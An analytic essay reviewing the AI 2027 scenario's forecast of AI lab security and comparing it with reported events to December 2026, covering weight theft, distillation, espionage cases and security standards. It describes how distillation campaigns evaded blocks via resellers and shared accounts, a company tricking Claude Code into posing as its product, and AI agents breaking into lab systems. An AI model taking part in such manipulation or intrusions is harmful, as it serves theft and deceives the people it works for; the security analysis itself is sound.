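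OpenBrain could respond by lowering the limit. Dean assumes better methods will halve the size of leading models between April and December 2027, and he halves the permitted rate to match. But each reduction leaves less capacity for legitimate traffic, and the limit doesn't help if thieves can access the fast links between training sites.

Upload limits are also hard to combine with selling a product. A company with hundreds of millions of users has to keep copies of its model in many data centres connected to the internet, and its ordinary replies could easily exceed 2 megabytes a second. Some sceptics argue that building a separate research system secure against state attackers would delay a leading company's training by months or years. The scenario partly avoids this difficulty because OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for internal use and sells smaller models. A real company could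 do the same only if it could afford to keep its best model off the market.

The reviewer still thought a single theft was plausible, though less likely than two. OpenBrain has only three main models to steal before its security becomes very good in December 2027, and progress is so fast that China has time for only a few operations lasting months. If AI progress were slower, China would have time for more attempts, and a model that took two months to copy would still be worth having. But OpenBrain would also have longer to build real defences, whereas in the scenario it has time only for a quick fix.

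### Copying abilities without stealing the weights

The reader who called the single theft naive also asked why China would need the weights when it could distil OpenBrain's models using only their outputs. The reviewer agreed that the security forecast had overlooked part of this problem, but thought the damage would depend on how companies make their models.

A company first pretrains a model by training it to predict huge amounts of text, which gives the model broad knowledge. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The reviewer did not think distilling a pretrained model would affect security much. But if most of a model's useful ability comes from reinforcement learning, a rival with a decent pretrained model of its own might copy that ability from a fairly small number of worked examples, without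 repeating the trial and error that produced them.

Upload limits designed for a 10-terabyte model file would do little to stop this. A billion words of a model's output take up about 6 gigabytes as plain text and could leave a data centre in under an hour at 5 terabytes a month. It is uncertain how much of a model's ability a rival could get from a given amount of text.

For most of the story, the objection is weaker than it would be for a real company with a public product. OpenBrain doesn't sell access to Agent-2 during this period, so DeepCent would need an insider to collect the outputs, or a way into the internal systems where Agent-2 does its research. From July 2027, DeepCent could query Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model that OpenBrain releases to the public. Agent-3-mini is less capable than Agent-3 but still better than the typical OpenBrain employee.

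The reviewer expected distillation to make a moderate difference to the forecast. He thought a company able to protect its algorithmic secrets could probably also stop rivals from distilling its internal models, since secrets are harder to protect. OpenBrain would then be safe from both leaks and distillation by December 2027. Until then, he expected China to copy at least what Agent-3 or Agent-4 had gained from reinforcement learning. He was less sure how much that would be worth, because the scenario assumes very large pretrained models, which companies may or may not build. If pretraining continues to provide most of a model's value, China still needs the large file of model weights, so upload limits remain useful.

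### Would China want Agent-2 enough to steal it?

Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that the theft would happen by February 2027, while other critics think the story makes it too easy to prevent. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms expects worse security than the scenario describes, with several spies still inside every major Western AI company in May 2027. He doubts the theft because he thinks China is happy to use its spies to collect research methods, but less keen to risk exposing them by stealing weights.

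Harms also thinks Chinese leaders are comfortable following slightly behind, and he isn't convinced that they see themselves as falling further back. He expects several American companies to have similar capabilities, whereas the scenario puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. In his version, a model as good as Agent-2 goes on sale around May 2027, because companies need to release their best work to attract staff and investors. China could then learn from the model by paying for access, without risking any spies.

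The strength of Harms's argument depends mainly on how fast AI is improving. If models are advancing at roughly their 2025 pace, China loses little by waiting three months, and the argument is strong. If Agent-2 triples the speed of research and each generation helps to build the next, three months could decide who leads, and avoiding the delay would be worth exposing some spies. Chinese leaders would also have to believe that this was happening, and Harms expects China's leader to be thinking mostly about keeping pace, not about AI that improves itself.

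A close race between American companies could also make theft easier. If three companies had models about as good as Agent-2, China could choose the one with the weakest security, and OpenBrain's upload limits would protect only its own model. In AI 2027, the trailing companies adopt some of the same staff vetting in May 2027, but their models are too far behind to be attractive targets.

Harms doesn't think removing the theft would change the story much. He finds it plausible that China would have started to nationalise its AI companies by then, and that American intelligence would notice and push Washington to react similarly. That could explain the tension in early 2027, but the theft also affects the central decision in the autumn. When OpenBrain's safety team asks to stop using Agent-4, the argument against them is that DeepCent is only two months behind. A pause would be easier to defend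 if China had no stolen model and were much further back. But in the future MIRI's essay describes, American leaders would face the same pressure without any theft. Harms would not be surprised if China had caught up by August 2027, or even taken the lead, by bringing its researchers together while the American companies kept competing.

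## The forecast against events up to December 2026

December 2026 falls just before the theft of Agent-2 in the story. Dean makes six claims about 2025 and 2026 that can be compared with what happened. Some concern facts that companies and intelligence agencies keep private, so public evidence can't settle those.

| Claim for 2025 and 2026 | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| American companies stay at WSL2 until 2026 and reach WSL3 by the end of it | Not testable | Outsiders can see some precautions, but not the chance of stopping an attack |
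| American companies stay at SSL2 | Partly borne out | Small teams broke into two leading companies, but the exact grade is unknown |
| About 1% of privileged staff are compromised | Not testable | Successful spies stay hidden |
| China is about six months behind | Roughly borne out | Lohn's 2026 estimate was also about half a year |
| Chinese companies publish their models and guard little | Mostly borne out | Leading companies still release weights, with some exceptions |
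| China starts merging its AI companies in mid-2026 | Contradicted so far | Leading companies still compete and release models separately |

### How far the scenario has got

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, have checked some of its predictions. Their *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated in February that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace, judging by measures such as benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. In July they added that newer data suggested about 75%. The result depends partly on how they combine the predictions. Because seven of the 15 concern computing power, they averaged by category. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75% in February too.

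The post doesn't grade Dean's security levels or his numbers of spies. However, AI Futures Project judged that AI's speed-up of research was behind schedule, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. This delay affects Dean's dates, because he expects companies to tighten security as AI speeds up their research.

A claim in the forecast may look wrong in December 2026 only because events are running late. If security developments, like AI progress, moved at 65% to 75% of the predicted pace, China would start merging its companies between about December 2026 and March 2027. American companies would reach WSL3 in the second half of 2027, and the theft of Agent-2 would happen between autumn 2027 and early 2028.

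The scenario puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, which looks wrong whatever the pace of AI progress. The AI Futures Project put the real lead at zero to two months, which supports Harms's expectation that several companies would have similar models.

### Model weights

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review backed by some 30 governments. This is consistent with the forecast, which places the first theft in February 2027. But it is weak evidence about security, because thieves have reason to keep a theft secret and a company might not notice or disclose it.

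In April 2026, outsiders got access to Claude Mythos without needing its weights. Anthropic had offered the model, which has strong hacking abilities, only to selected partners. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum got in on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* reports that they went through an outside supplier's systems and that Anthropic found no sign that they had got any further.

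These accounts give no reason to lower Anthropic's WSL, because no one stole the weights. But a group with regular access to a model can distil it. The Mythos case suggests that a limited release to partners offers much less protection than keeping a model in-house, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2.

Companies' commitments offer some evidence about their WSL. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, the attackers that WSL3 should stop, while others had made no public commitment. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls under its ASL-3 standard, including early limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. Dean expected companies to adopt such limits in 2026, so Anthropic started ahead of the forecast.

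Anthropic acted because it could no longer rule out that its latest model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, whereas Dean expected the speed-up in AI research to prompt companies. Anthropic doesn't promise that its standard will stop sophisticated insiders, so meeting the standard would not by itself put the company at WSL3.

Work towards SL5, the highest security level, has begun, but on a slower timetable than in the scenario. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, brings together security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. A company that had prepared for years could then switch to full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain reaches WSL5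 in December 2027, ten months after a theft it had barely prepared for.

Under the draft, the weights would stay in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Hardware would limit how much data could leave an enclave, and staff would carry larger amounts by hand on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues warn that this might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027. They leave open whether encryption can protect the long-distance links such training needs against a state.

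The draft also calls for AI chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them or tampers with the hardware. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor for some of this protection, and adding such features to a new chip takes years. Even a company that met the draft could fall short of WSL5, because the draft describes security that "could plausibly thwart" a top state operation, while Dean requires a 95% chance of doing so. WSL5 by the end of 2027 therefore looks unlikely, unless AI shortens the work as much as Dean assumes.

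### Algorithmic secrets

In July 2026 RAND published a scale with much the same purpose as Dean's SSL. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five grades of attacker. They also catalogue 44 ways of obtaining a company's methods, in nine categories. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, a programme to detect disloyal staff, separate networks and checks on suppliers. ISL4 and ISL5 require isolation that would change how researchers live and work.

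Dean's SSL grades the chance that an attacker gets more than a kilobyte of the month's best material, while RAND's scale lists precautions. An auditor could check whether a company had the precautions for ISL3, but this wouldn't give the probability of a leak. RAND also lets a company decide which methods to protect, with how long a method stays valuable as one of several factors. A two-year-old method that no rival has discovered could deserve the highest protection under RAND's system, but its loss wouldn't count under Dean's definition.

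The two scales can still be used together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for WSL4 but only ISL2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. Dean's OpenBrain has a similar imbalance in December 2026, with WSL3 and SSL2. The RAND team thought that most leading developers might already be taking the measures at the lower levels and could probably begin on ISL3. That is consistent with SSL2, though the team's view was an impression rather than the result of an audit.

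Break-ins in autumn 2026 suggest that the true grade may have been lower. In September, three researchers from a small Indian firm, Hacktron, broke into OpenAI with the help of a Claude model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. A month later, AI agents run by the security start-up Cathedral found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

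AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists meeting notes, pay details and Slack messages among the information Cathedral reached. Anthropic said the researchers had not accessed its source code or weights, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before they reported it. Dean had named Slack as a way to steal secrets without an insider. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, called this the scariest hack of the period because OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work through Slack.

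Neither break-in proves that a company failed SSL2, because that depends on whether the intruders could have taken a kilobyte of the month's most useful research, and ordinary office messages might contain none of it. But the attackers' resources were closer to those of a professional hacker than to those of a million-dollar operation. AI agents have also increased what a small team can do since RAND set its grades in 2024, so a company whose defences stay the same will fall to a lower grade.

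Companies can also give secrets away by accident. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published a debugging file with an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to a blog post by the company Digital Applied, outsiders could use the file to reconstruct all 512,000 lines of the program's source code, and thousands of developers had examined it within hours. The file exposed no weights, but it probably revealed some algorithmic insights, which RAND defines to include the software built around a model to make it more capable.

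Dean expected American companies to make no significant changes to office security through 2026, which seems to have been too pessimistic. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had introduced fingerprint scans for some rooms, isolated some of its technology from outside networks and restricted which staff could discuss sensitive projects. These measures are a start on the compartments that RAND recommends, but they didn't prevent the following year's break-in.

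### Spies, court cases and job moves

The clearest proven case of stolen AI secrets began in May 2022, well before the forecast, when Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, started copying thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that runs them in large clusters. He was secretly working with Chinese technology companies at the time and founded one of his own. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

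Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. It doesn't require that the government recruited the thief. Ding's case shows that one employee can take a great deal of valuable material, but we can't infer from it how many employees are working for Chinese intelligence. He was arrested in March 2024, almost two years after he first copied material. With a similar delay, a spy who started leaking in late 2026 might not be caught until late 2028.

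A count of convictions therefore gives only a minimum. Dean's figures imply ten compromised employees at the leading American company at the end of 2025 and 20 a year later. Finding none of them by now would be equally unsurprising whether he was right or the true number was zero.

Other accusations involve rival American companies. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had taken confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

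Researchers can also take knowledge to China by changing jobs. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist later that year. Such moves are legal, and neither is evidence of theft, but a senior researcher brings years of experience of what works and what fails. Dean's count of compromised employees excludes such people because it covers only those who leak while they still have access.

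### The American warnings about distillation

Most of what American officials said publicly about Chinese copying in 2026 concerned distillation. The accusations go back to 2024, when, according to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published statements about distillation in 2026, which Toner (2026) cited in testimony to the US Senate. In an April memo, the White House accused actors based mostly in China of using proxy accounts to extract abilities from American models, according to the Axios article *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (Sabin, 2026).

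The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the most detailed official accusation in a joint advisory in September. They say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

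The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and sent requests through resellers that hid the source. When one route was blocked, software switched to another. The requests targeted skills such as programming and step-by-step reasoning. MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own software development and tried to trick it into responding as if it were a MiniMax product.

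Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek copied American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but its list of the copied models includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 itself came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3 and given the wrong end date. These inconsistencies are a reason to be careful with the details, but they do little to weaken the main accusation, which matches what the American companies had reported. Those companies do have a commercial interest in restricting Chinese rivals.

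The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. The number of requests isn't enough to establish this, since a company could use distillation heavily and still depend on its own research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's results at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation.

Upload limits designed to protect weights would not stop distillation on this scale, and a company can't simply cut off its customers. Toner told the Senate that companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. The agencies suggest watching for unusual patterns of use, sharing information between companies and subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers.

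These measures would make distillation harder, but a company that can switch between many accounts and resellers would probably still get a lot of data. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, also doubted that the American government's plans in the spring would worry Chinese AI companies.

### The gap between America and China

Lohn estimated in 2026 that Chinese models were about half a year behind the American leaders, which matches Dean's six months. But Lohn's is a single estimate, and Dean's figure is specifically the gap between China's best model and the best one inside an American company.

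A comparison of released models could overstate or understate that gap, because companies in both countries may have better unreleased models. Benchmarks add more uncertainty, because a model trained to imitate another may do better on standard tests than on unfamiliar work.

A gap this small doesn't show that secrets leaked. Chinese companies employ strong researchers who make their own discoveries and read published American work. The companies also hire people from American companies. Some methods are also visible from outside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Once OpenAI released one, competitors knew the idea worked and could try to reproduce it.

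Distillation may also help explain the small gap. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. If so, the gap is small partly because Moonshot could query a model that Anthropic sold access to. Showing that spies made a difference would require finding a method in a Chinese model that its developers could not plausibly have discovered, bought, read about or inferred.

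### Openness and merger in China

Dean expected Chinese companies to keep publishing their work while they were behind, and the best of them mostly have. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 in 2025, and DeepSeek publishes its weights and detailed technical papers. But Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025.

A company that publishes its models can still guard other things closely. In March 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. At about the same time, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Dean expected Chinese companies to guard their staff closely only in 2027, so this part of the tightening began early.

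The merger is the forecast's least accurate claim so far. In September, the American advisory still described six companies with their own models and distillation campaigns, and said only that the government was likely aware of what they were doing.

The government could have started to pool chips or research among the companies without announcing it, and at the slower pace of AI progress the merger would only just be due. But a state that wanted a single project would probably first have stopped its leading companies from publishing their weights.
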